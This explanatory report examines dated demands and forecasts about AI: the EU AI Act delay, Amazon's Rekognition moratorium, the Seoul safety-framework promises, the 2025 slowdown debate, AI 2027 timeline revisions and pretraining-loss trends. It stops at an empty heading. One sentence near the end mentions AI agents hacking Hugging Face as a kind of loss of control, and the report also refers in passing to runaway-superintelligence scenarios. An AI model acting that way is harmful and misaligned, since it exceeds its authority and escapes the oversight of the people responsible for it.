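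## Which dated demands about AI have been met?

Three cases went better than the pause letter, though none was a complete success. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the European Union (EU) to pause some of its rules on AI, and about a year later they got part of what they asked for. Amazon stopped letting the police use its face-recognition software in 2020. Several AI companies also published safety plans that they had promised to finish by February 2025.

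### The request to delay the EU's AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, had to comply from 2 August 2025. Under the original timetable, "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, credit checks and law enforcement, had until August 2026. High-risk AI built into products such as medical devices had until August 2027.

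The companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and the French AI developer Mistral, published their letter on 3 July, 30 days before the general-purpose duties began. They asked Ursula von der Leyen for a "two-year clock-stop" on those duties and the high-risk ones, as Kroet reported in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025).

The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters there was "no grace period" and "no pause", because the deadlines were in the law and the Commission had to enforce it. But the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025) also shows that he mentioned a package of simplifications planned for later in the year. When a reporter asked about the technical standards companies were waiting for, he replied, "They will be ready when they will be ready." In September a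 second official, Yvo Volman, ruled out "an overall moratorium" at a hearing in the European Parliament, according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025).

Eight weeks after that hearing, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the Parliament, describes the terms. The high-risk duties would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, or 12 months after for AI in products. Even without that confirmation, they would start by 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The Parliament and the member states rejected the link to compliance tools and kept only the two final dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

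The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started. This looks like the deadline effect from research on bargaining. If the legislators had not agreed in time, the old dates would have applied whether or not anyone was ready.

The companies had asked for a 24-month delay, but got 16 months for most high-risk uses and 12 months for AI in products. The duties on general-purpose models started on time, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendment does not suspend them. The amendment also bans AI systems that create realistic sexual images of people without their consent.

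### How much did the companies' letter matter?

The letter probably made little difference by itself, because the Act's timetable was already at risk. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume that its system meets the Act's requirements. Without a standard, the company has to work out for itself what would satisfy a regulator. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards by April 2025. They missed that date, and the Commission gave them until August 2026, the month in which the high-risk duties were due to begin. By September 2025 the two bodies expected to deliver the first standards in the second half of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, they adopted one,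 on quality management, on 12 July 2026. Companies would have had three weeks to apply it before the high-risk duties began.

The amendment cites late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the new dates. These delays were real and began before the letter, though legislators could be expected to prefer this explanation to one about lobbying.

Governments had also asked for a delay before the companies did. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table*, reported a month before the letter that Poland wanted to postpone rules for which standards were missing, and that the Commission was already considering the idea. At a meeting of ministers on 5 June, Czechia suggested a two-year delay, the same length the companies would request. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said there that "we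 should not rule out postponing some parts" if standards and guidelines were late. IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* quotes an aide in the European Parliament who thought the Commission was "heavily divided". The companies were therefore asking for something that some officials wanted, and governments that agreed with them had votes on the amendment.

The letter was one of several lobbying efforts. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), the trade body DIGITALEUROPE says it has led industry calls to simplify the Act since early 2025. The US government was also pressing the EU. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, report in *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) that the digital industry's yearly spending on lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151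 million. They also compare the Commission's proposals with the industry's position papers and find close matches, especially on data protection. The matches are some evidence of influence, but they are weaker evidence for the high-risk delay, because officials could see that the standards were late without reading a position paper.

Opponents of the delay also made a dated demand, to keep the existing dates. In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), civil-society groups argued that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards that companies now gave as a reason to stop the clock. The standards bodies attributed the lateness to highly complex work, the time needed to reach consensus and the large number of experts who were new to drafting standards. If the civil-society groups are right, some companies benefited from a delay they had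 helped to cause. Either way, the missing standards were a better argument for postponement than the signatures of 40 chief executives. In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the meetings of EU governments, still supported a pause because of the missing standards, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

### Amazon's year without police customers

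Amazon's case is closer to the pause letter, because the company suspended police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition software, for a fixed time so that the government could write rules. Police departments had used it to match photographs of suspects. Gizmodo Australia's *Amazon has extended the moratorium on police use* (2021) reports that the software had once wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to criminals, and that two independent studies in 2019 found its results inaccurate or biased. Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman, had been sending Amazon questions for nearly two years, and complained in *Rep Gomez Letter to Jeff Bezos* (2020) that most had "gone ignored" or received poor answers.

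On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced that it would bar police from using its Rekognition software for one year. The company hoped that the moratorium "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules" (*We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*). Organisations that look for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using the software.

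Amazon itself chose the one-year length of its moratorium on police use of its facial recognition technology. Campaigners wanted the police to stop using face recognition altogether, and some of them called the announcement a "public relations stunt", as Thorbecke reported in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* (2020). Six days after the announcement, Gomez wrote to ask how the moratorium would work in practice. Microsoft set no end date, and its president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell the technology to police departments until there was a national law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use*.

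Congress did not pass limits on face recognition during the year. Democrats had included some in a police reform bill, among them a ban on using it with officers' body cameras. But by May 2021 none of the proposals in Congress had gained "any meaningful traction", according to The Hill's *Amazon extends facial recognition moratorium for police*. On 18 May Amazon extended its ban on police use of its technology "until further notice" without giving a reason.

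The campaigners had now got more from the company than it first offered, but not what they wanted from the government. Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union called the threats from police use "identical" to those of the year before (ACLU, 2021). Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future asked Congress for a federal ban (Common Dreams, 2021).

The open-ended extension also removed the deadline. Amazon could lift its ban at any time without breaking a promise, and no one expected Congress to act by a particular date anymore.

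This counts against the pause letter's assumption that a pause would help governments catch up. A real pause on a much narrower technology, which some legislators already wanted to restrict, lasted a full year without producing a federal law. It did keep police from using one company's software during that year, which had some value for people the software might have misidentified.

### The promises made at Seoul

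The Seoul promises that the red-lines organisers hoped to build on had a deadline. In May 2024, 16 AI companies told the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a safety framework, a document setting out its risk thresholds and how it measures severe risks. According to the law firm Freshfields, the companies would release details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Four more companies joined after Seoul, and the British government last added names to its list three days before the Paris summit, according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

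The number of companies that kept the promise depends on what counts as keeping it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies that had published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. So at most 12 of the 20 companies published one on time, and eight still had not published one ten months after the deadline.

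Fewer companies kept the promise in full. Nine days after the Paris summit opened, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that a majority of the original 16 had not done so, which leaves at most seven that had. The group named Meta, xAI and Mistral among those that fell short. Meta and xAI are still on METR's list, because a company can publish a framework that is late or leaves out something it promised. Mistral is not on the list, and five months after missing the deadline it signed the letter asking the EU for two more years.

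The Midas Project argued that companies should not gain a good reputation from safety promises they don't keep. It published a tracker comparing the companies' conduct with their promises, which was possible because the companies had specified a document and a date. Unlike the organisers of the pause letter, campaigners did not have to persuade anyone that the request was reasonable, because the companies had already agreed to it.

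### The campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute over the Seoul promises concerned a part with no clear date. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable model available, without publishing any information about safety tests. Nine days later, its head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. Google said it had tested the model before release, but Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) pointed out that the company had promised at Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments.

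Google later published a safety report, but PauseAI kept campaigning. Its supporters protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June. On 29 August it released an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of violating its commitments. TIME reported that the signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. The letter, PauseAI UK's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), is addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and refers to a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments.

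Google could partly defend itself, because it had published a framework, which was the part of the promise with a deadline, and the commitments set no number of days for reporting on each new model. But a report on safety tests is much less useful if it appears after the public has started using the model, so the parliamentarians' complaint was reasonable even if Google had not missed a date. To close this gap, they asked for a "specific timeline" for safety reports on all future models, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025).

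Google DeepMind was a convenient target for PauseAI because it has its headquarters in London, where British parliamentarians have some influence, and cares about its reputation for safety. Mistral committed a plainer breach by publishing no framework, but embarrassing it in Westminster would have achieved little. Campaigners can use a broken promise most effectively against a company that wants a reputation for keeping its promises, and that company is often not the worst offender.

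### How do these cases differ from the unmet demands?

The table compares the three cases with the pause letter and the two demands dated 2026.

| Request | Could the addressee comply alone? | Cost of complying | Cost of missing the date | Action or delay? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the AI Act by two years | No, but no single country had a veto | Low for legislators; weaker protection for the public in the meantime | High: duties would start without standards | Delay | Partly met |
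| Stop police use of Rekognition | Yes | Lost police business | Campaigners set no date; Amazon faced criticism during mass protests | Stop | Met for a year, then extended |
| Publish safety frameworks by February 2025 | Yes | Low: companies set their own thresholds | Criticism | Action | At most 12 of 20 on time |
| Pause training for six months | Yes in principle, but companies feared their rivals | Possibly high, though few known training runs would have stopped | Criticism | Stop | Unmet |
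| Conclude an autonomous-weapons treaty by 2026 | No, and the consensus rule gave every state a veto | High for states developing such weapons | Criticism | Action | In effect missed |
| Agree on AI red lines by the end of 2026 | No | High for some states and developers | Criticism | Action | Still open |

Amazon could stop without anyone else's agreement, and companies could write safety frameworks without it too. Being able to act alone surely helped, but it was not enough. Mistral could have written a framework by itself and did not, and in 2023 any laboratory could have stopped training large models without waiting for the others. The EU's legislators could not act alone, yet they changed the law within eight months of the Commission's proposal. They had a procedure for overruling a minority, which the governments discussing autonomous weapons lacked.

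Who bears the cost seems to explain more. According to Niestadt, the Commission estimated that the new timetable for high-risk rules would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. People whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a job or a loan before December 2027 may lose from the new timetable, and they had no vote on the amendment. A pause in training, by contrast, would have put the costs on the companies that had to decide whether to stop.

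The Seoul promises were easy to keep at first, because a company could choose thresholds that its models were far from reaching. The promise to stop if a model crosses a threshold is harder to keep, and a company that published its framework on time in 2025 has not shown that it would keep it.

Governments and companies sometimes grant delays more readily than they act, but not always. In Brussels, European companies won a delay to duties that they would otherwise have had to meet, and a pause was easier for Amazon to announce than a permanent ban. The pause letter also asked for a delay, but to work that companies were eager to do, and it got nothing.

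The consequences of inaction also differed. If Brussels had not acted, companies and national authorities would have faced rules they were not ready for, whereas the countries developing autonomous weapons could carry on developing them. Campaigns for new restrictions will usually be in this weaker position, since the existing situation suits those refusing the restrictions.

Six cases are too few to prove a general rule. They are also well known, and other companies and governments may have quietly met or ignored many requests in ways that don't fit the pattern. The results are hard to score, too. The European companies' request failed if only full compliance by the original date counts, and the campaign against Rekognition succeeded if it only matters whether Amazon stopped. Several of the possible causes also occur together. The Seoul companies could comply alone and without giving up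 much, so it is unclear from their record which of the two mattered. Separating these causes would require a case where a single company could meet the demand by itself, would have to give up a lot to do so, and would be punished for missing it. None of the six cases meets all three conditions.

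## What was the 2025 claim that AI is slowing, and did it hold up?

The red-lines organisers chose the end of 2026 as their deadline partly because they expected AI to become dangerous soon. By the time they launched their campaign in September 2025, many commentators thought AI progress was levelling off. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August, and many users found it a smaller advance than they had expected from the successor to GPT-4.

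The best-known case for a slowdown came from Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who writes for The New Yorker. The magazine introduced his article, *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, by saying that GPT-5 was the latest product to suggest that progress had stalled. Newport wrote that the views of critics like Gary Marcus now seemed "increasingly moderate" (quoted in onfocus, 2025). Marcus had argued for years that making language models bigger would not make them reliable.

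On 23 August NPR opened an interview with Newport by reading out an introduction, written by ChatGPT, about whether AI had "hit a ceiling". According to the transcript on NSPR (2025), the presenter then listed the month's bad news: GPT-5 had disappointed consumers, MIT researchers had cast doubt on the value of AI at work, Sam Altman had suggested there might be an AI bubble, and technology shares had dipped.

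The 2025 slowdown narrative combined four claims: companies were getting less out of pretraining, the newest products were disappointing, businesses earned little from AI, and general AI would arrive later than its promoters said. People often treated evidence for one claim as evidence for all four, even though a company can lose money on a very capable model and a model can improve a lot with little gain from pretraining.

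### What was the evidence in 2025?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers train it further to make it useful. Newport's article starts from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI on how models improve as developers scale up pretraining. A Learning Day's *What if AI doesn’t get much better than this?* (2025) quotes Newport's comparison with cars, in which pretraining builds the car and post-training "soups it up". He compares GPT-3 to a sedan and GPT-4 to a sports car, and says that when this progression faltered, the industry turned to post-training the models it already had.

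Outsiders could not check this directly in 2025 because OpenAI had not published its pretraining results. The comparison also understated the importance of post-training. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to build "reasoning" models that work through a problem before replying. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with one of these models, o3. Their pretraining results were about equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scored 149. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so people could already use a model that was much better, mostly for reasons other than improved pretraining.

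The disappointment with GPT-5 had some basis. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, GPT-5 scored 150 and o3 about 147, so people who already used o3 got a small improvement. The name GPT-5 suggested another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released much of the improvement under other names.

METR's measurements gave a very different impression from the reviews. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It put GPT-5's time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. It originally estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year, and noted that the pace since 2024 might be faster. *METR Time Horizons* reports a later update in which the doubling time for recent models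 was about 3.5 months, or more than tenfold growth a year.

These tests mostly cover software tasks with a clear right answer, so they are weak evidence about ordinary office work. METR itself had produced some of the best evidence that capable models don't automatically make people more productive. In July 2025 it reported a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on real tasks in large software projects, with AI allowed or forbidden at random. They took about 20% longer with AI, according to WordSpike's *What If AI Makes Us Less Productive?* (2025), a summary of a podcast in which Newport discussed the trial. When allowed AI, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is not evidence about GPT-5.

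The MIT research was more widely quoted, mainly for its finding that about 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. This was a reasonable warning to investors, but it doesn't show that the models had stopped improving. Companies can fail to benefit from a good model because their staff don't know where to use it.

The best evidence for the claim that general AI would come later was the opinion of people who knew the technology well. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a much longer timeline than many in the field did. Asked what the bottlenecks were, he replied, "Actually making it work." FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company, cited the exchange to support its own view that AI would take about three times as long to surpass human programmers as other forecasters predicted.

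### How did critics use it against advocates?

Newport was mainly answering company executives. In a blog post with the same title as his article, he cited the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Donald Trump on AI, instead challenged the people who warned about AI. On 9 August, two days after the release of GPT-5, he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". "Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity. According to Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), Sacks argued that doomers had expected one model to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He said that the leading models were instead performing about equally well, with companies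 repeatedly overtaking one another and models developing different strengths.

Sacks mentioned "strong improvement" in the same post and did not say that progress had stopped. He argued that companies could not keep overtaking each other if one of them had a runaway lead. Fortune (2025) lists competition as the first of his four reasons for optimism about the economy. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) notes that he called the situation "Goldilocks" but allowed that it could change.

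Sacks was right that nobody had a runaway lead in August 2025. But the best-known runaway scenario, *AI 2027*, places that phase in 2027, so he declared it wrong well before anyone could know. Competition also probably shouldn't reassure people who worry about losing control of AI. The pause letter's signers had objected to a race between laboratories, and close rivals have more reason to race than a company with a safe lead.

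By November, Sacks was blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he described as a $1 billion plot funded by wealthy supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money (Fortune (2025)). He was attacking the advocates' motives, and his accusation didn't depend on how fast AI was improving.

Someone can believe AI progress is slowing and still want AI regulated. Marcus doubted that large language models would lead to general AI, yet he had signed both the pause letter and the red-lines call.

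Many advocates did not change their minds. Late in 2025, MIT Technology Review published interviews with them in a package called "Hype Correction". The interviewer wrote in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that it was "a weird time to be an AI doomer". Those who explained why they were still worried included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the policy researcher Helen Toner and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had the most to explain because he had published a detailed scenario with dates.

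### What happened to the dates in *AI 2027*?

Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI. On 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an invented company, OpenBrain, automates first programming and then AI research. AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to a co-author's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. The team said they aimed for accuracy and were not recommending the scenario, so it is a dated forecast rather than a dated demand. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

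The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for general AI, but they thought it would probably arrive later. General AI can't arrive much earlier than 2027 but could arrive decades after it, so the median (the date with a 50% chance on either side) is later than the most likely year. The table gives the medians of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

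| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Newspapers noticed the delay around the turn of the year, when the group had a new forecasting model. Under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the Irish Examiner reported that the new forecast put superintelligence in 2034 instead of 2027.

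That figure compares the old most likely year with a median from the new model. The model's website also showed results based on Lifland's assumptions by default, which some journalists mistook for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's own median had moved by two to three years. The Irish Examiner did quote him as saying that the group's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". Still, the authors are partly to blame, because they put 2027 in the title and did not display their medians prominently.

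The delay was real. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, but they considered this a worse guide than averaging over categories. By August, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%.

The scenario described early 2026 as a time of "Coding Automation", which the authors think was accurate. They did worse on politics and society. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and their biggest error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen.

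In the spring their dates started to move earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than the project had assumed and AI had become much better at programming.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much bigger change to their forecasts on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think that in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress, a company will probably have AI so good at research that the company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

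Lifland and colleagues' main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. As recently as August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% under even their fastest model.

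Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to take a lot on trust. The authors were surprised by slow progress in 2025 and by fast progress in 2026, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on their latest date.

In July 2026 they made a dated demand of their own, calling for governments and companies to delay superintelligence until 2040. In November they said it was urgent to pause frontier development or slow it substantially.

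### Did pretraining stall?

OpenAI's pretraining did slow for a while, but then sped up sharply. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, reports how well OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 predict text before post-training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the red-lines call and wants laboratories to use this measure as a basis for shared safety standards.

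The measure is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute it. A tester gives the model the start of a text and notes the probability p that the model assigned to each token that actually comes next. For N tokens,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A lower loss means better predictions of text. OpenAI measured loss on code from its own software, which it had kept out of the training data.

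*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

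So Newport had a point about the period he was describing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. Raschka thinks the same data support his view that pretraining never plateaued and was merely "boring". His view is hard to accept for the years before 2026, though he is right about what came after.

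Newport mistakenly treated the lull as a likely limit of the technology. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests that the lull came from OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and that OpenAI then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast fall since February is partly catching up and may not last. OpenAI concedes that the data come from a small sample of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it.

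*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes a similar curve for Anthropic, where Kaplan is now chief science officer. The loss of Anthropic's models has also been falling. But Kaplan warns that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which is how o3 could be so much better than GPT-4o.

METR's researchers have also noted the opposite case, in which OpenAI's loss broke with its earlier trend but indices of overall capability did not. To explain this, they suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, in a note that METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research (Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026)).

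### Did the models stop getting better?

The claim did not hold up, as the next few months made fairly clear. The programmer Willison considers November 2025 an inflection point for coding agents, programs that write and run code by themselves, because Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 made them noticeably more useful. METR put Opus 4.5's time horizon at four hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher. That is more than double the figure for GPT-5, which was released less than four months earlier.

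Epoch AI's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 159 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, a rate of roughly 15 points a year. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported a new high of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which implies about 23 points a year since March. The two rates are only approximately comparable because Epoch recalculates scores as new test results come in.

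Some of the strongest evidence came from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of an error, as Retraction Watch reported. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. A model that could only repeat familiar patterns could hardly have done this. However, mathematicians can check a proof conclusively, and AI may improve more slowly at work where answers are harder to check.

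Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of capability accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth did not, perhaps because it uses unusual programming tasks that allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not specifically trained their models for those conditions.

### Did businesses start to earn money from AI?

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project. Anthropic's total revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and had passed an annual rate of $10 billion. Willison later wrote that Anthropic was strongly rumoured to be close to its first profitable quarter, and that some customers were surprised by how much their staff spent on AI.

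High spending shows that customers expect AI to be worth the money, which is weaker evidence that it is. A more recent METR study found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as fast at coding on average, but people who build AI may well overestimate how much it helps them.

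The 2025 doubts about returns were therefore more reasonable than the doubts about capability. Doubts about AI developers' revenue have since become much less convincing, but it is still unclear how much their customers gain. It is also unclear whether there is a bubble, since even rapidly growing revenue might not repay what investors have put into data centres.

### Is general AI further away than people thought?

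Opinion has moved towards earlier dates during 2026, though people still disagree widely. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raised their estimate of the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30% (Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*). Dwarkesh Patel, to whom Karpathy had explained his doubts a year earlier, wrote in an essay on 13 November that he now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. The results in mathematics were a major reason for the change.

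The forecasts with the shortest timelines assume that AI is already speeding up AI research, which is harder to show than improvement in the models themselves. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal measure of capability kept rising at a steady rate, so the report doesn't support the claim that AI is slowing. But it does suggest that a company can automate much of its programming without improving its models any faster. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, so the company's account is not entirely consistent.

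Another objection comes from nostalgebraist (2024), who commented on METR's Anthropic report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of notes. OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The pseudonymous writer asks why anyone should attribute the second change to AI doing research when Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If that is right, the speed-up behind the newest *AI 2027* forecast could be a one-time change, and progress might not keep accelerating.

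The researcher Ege Erdil debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast on 27 November. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI capabilities produces systems better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he still expects AI to keep improving. For 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the two agreed that even the lower probability is high enough for society to need a serious plan.

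## Should a missed date make people trust a campaign less?

People who think so usually appeal to Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. Applied to a campaign, the argument goes like this:

1. A campaign names a date.
2. The date passes and nothing visible happens.
3. People conclude that the campaign was wrong.
4. They pay less attention to its next warning.

In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers can see that there is no wolf. A dated demand is more like a shepherd asking the village to build a fence by Friday. If there is no fence on Saturday, the shepherd has learned that the villagers didn't want to build one, but this isn't evidence about wolves. A dated forecast is closer to the boy's cry, but to judge it, people still need to know what the forecaster predicted and how confidently.

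Sometimes a predicted harm doesn't happen because people acted on the warning. Programmers spent years repairing software that would have misread the year 2000, and when few systems failed, some people decided there had never been a problem.

### Who has accused AI campaigners of crying wolf?

Critics have mostly made this charge against forecasts. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong", according to Obsolete. His verdict and a similar one from David Sacks came well before the dates in *AI 2027*.

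Gary Marcus, who wants more work on AI safety, made this argument in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He feared a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive" and quoted the writer Casey Mock, who considers the doomers' predictions wrong "nearly without exception". But Marcus's main complaint is that talk of imminent AGI attracted investment to AI companies and helped convince the US government that it had to have the technology. This suggests that investors and officials took the warnings seriously, unlike the villagers in the fable, who stopped believing the boy. Marcus could be right on both counts if investors and officials believe the warnings now and the public loses patience later.

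Other critics doubt the danger itself. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) listed past warnings about lost jobs and loss of control and concluded, "None of that has come to pass." Jones also cited Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, and Elon Musk's prediction of people on Mars. These were optimistic predictions by businessmen, so their failure is poor evidence about safety researchers. It is also unclear that none of the warnings had come true, since AI agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, which is a kind of loss of control, though far short of extinction.

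Some people sympathetic to the cause have raised the same worry. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a user asked whether the *AI 2027* team believed its own dates or wanted to scare people with a short timeline. In the second case, the user thought, the team might be exhausting people and crying wolf. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had honestly thought the timeline was that short. This answers the charge of manipulation, but the forecast could still be wrong.

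People who never believed a warning can't lose much trust when its date passes. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026), a programmer's blog post, offers another explanation for public scepticism. At a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, wennerberg asked why activists worried about extinction and opponents of data centres have so little in common, and the audience laughed. wennerberg thinks few outsiders take the extinction warnings very seriously, and partly blames researchers who mention the danger as if it were a fun fact or bury it under dry qualifications.

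### How have advocates replied?

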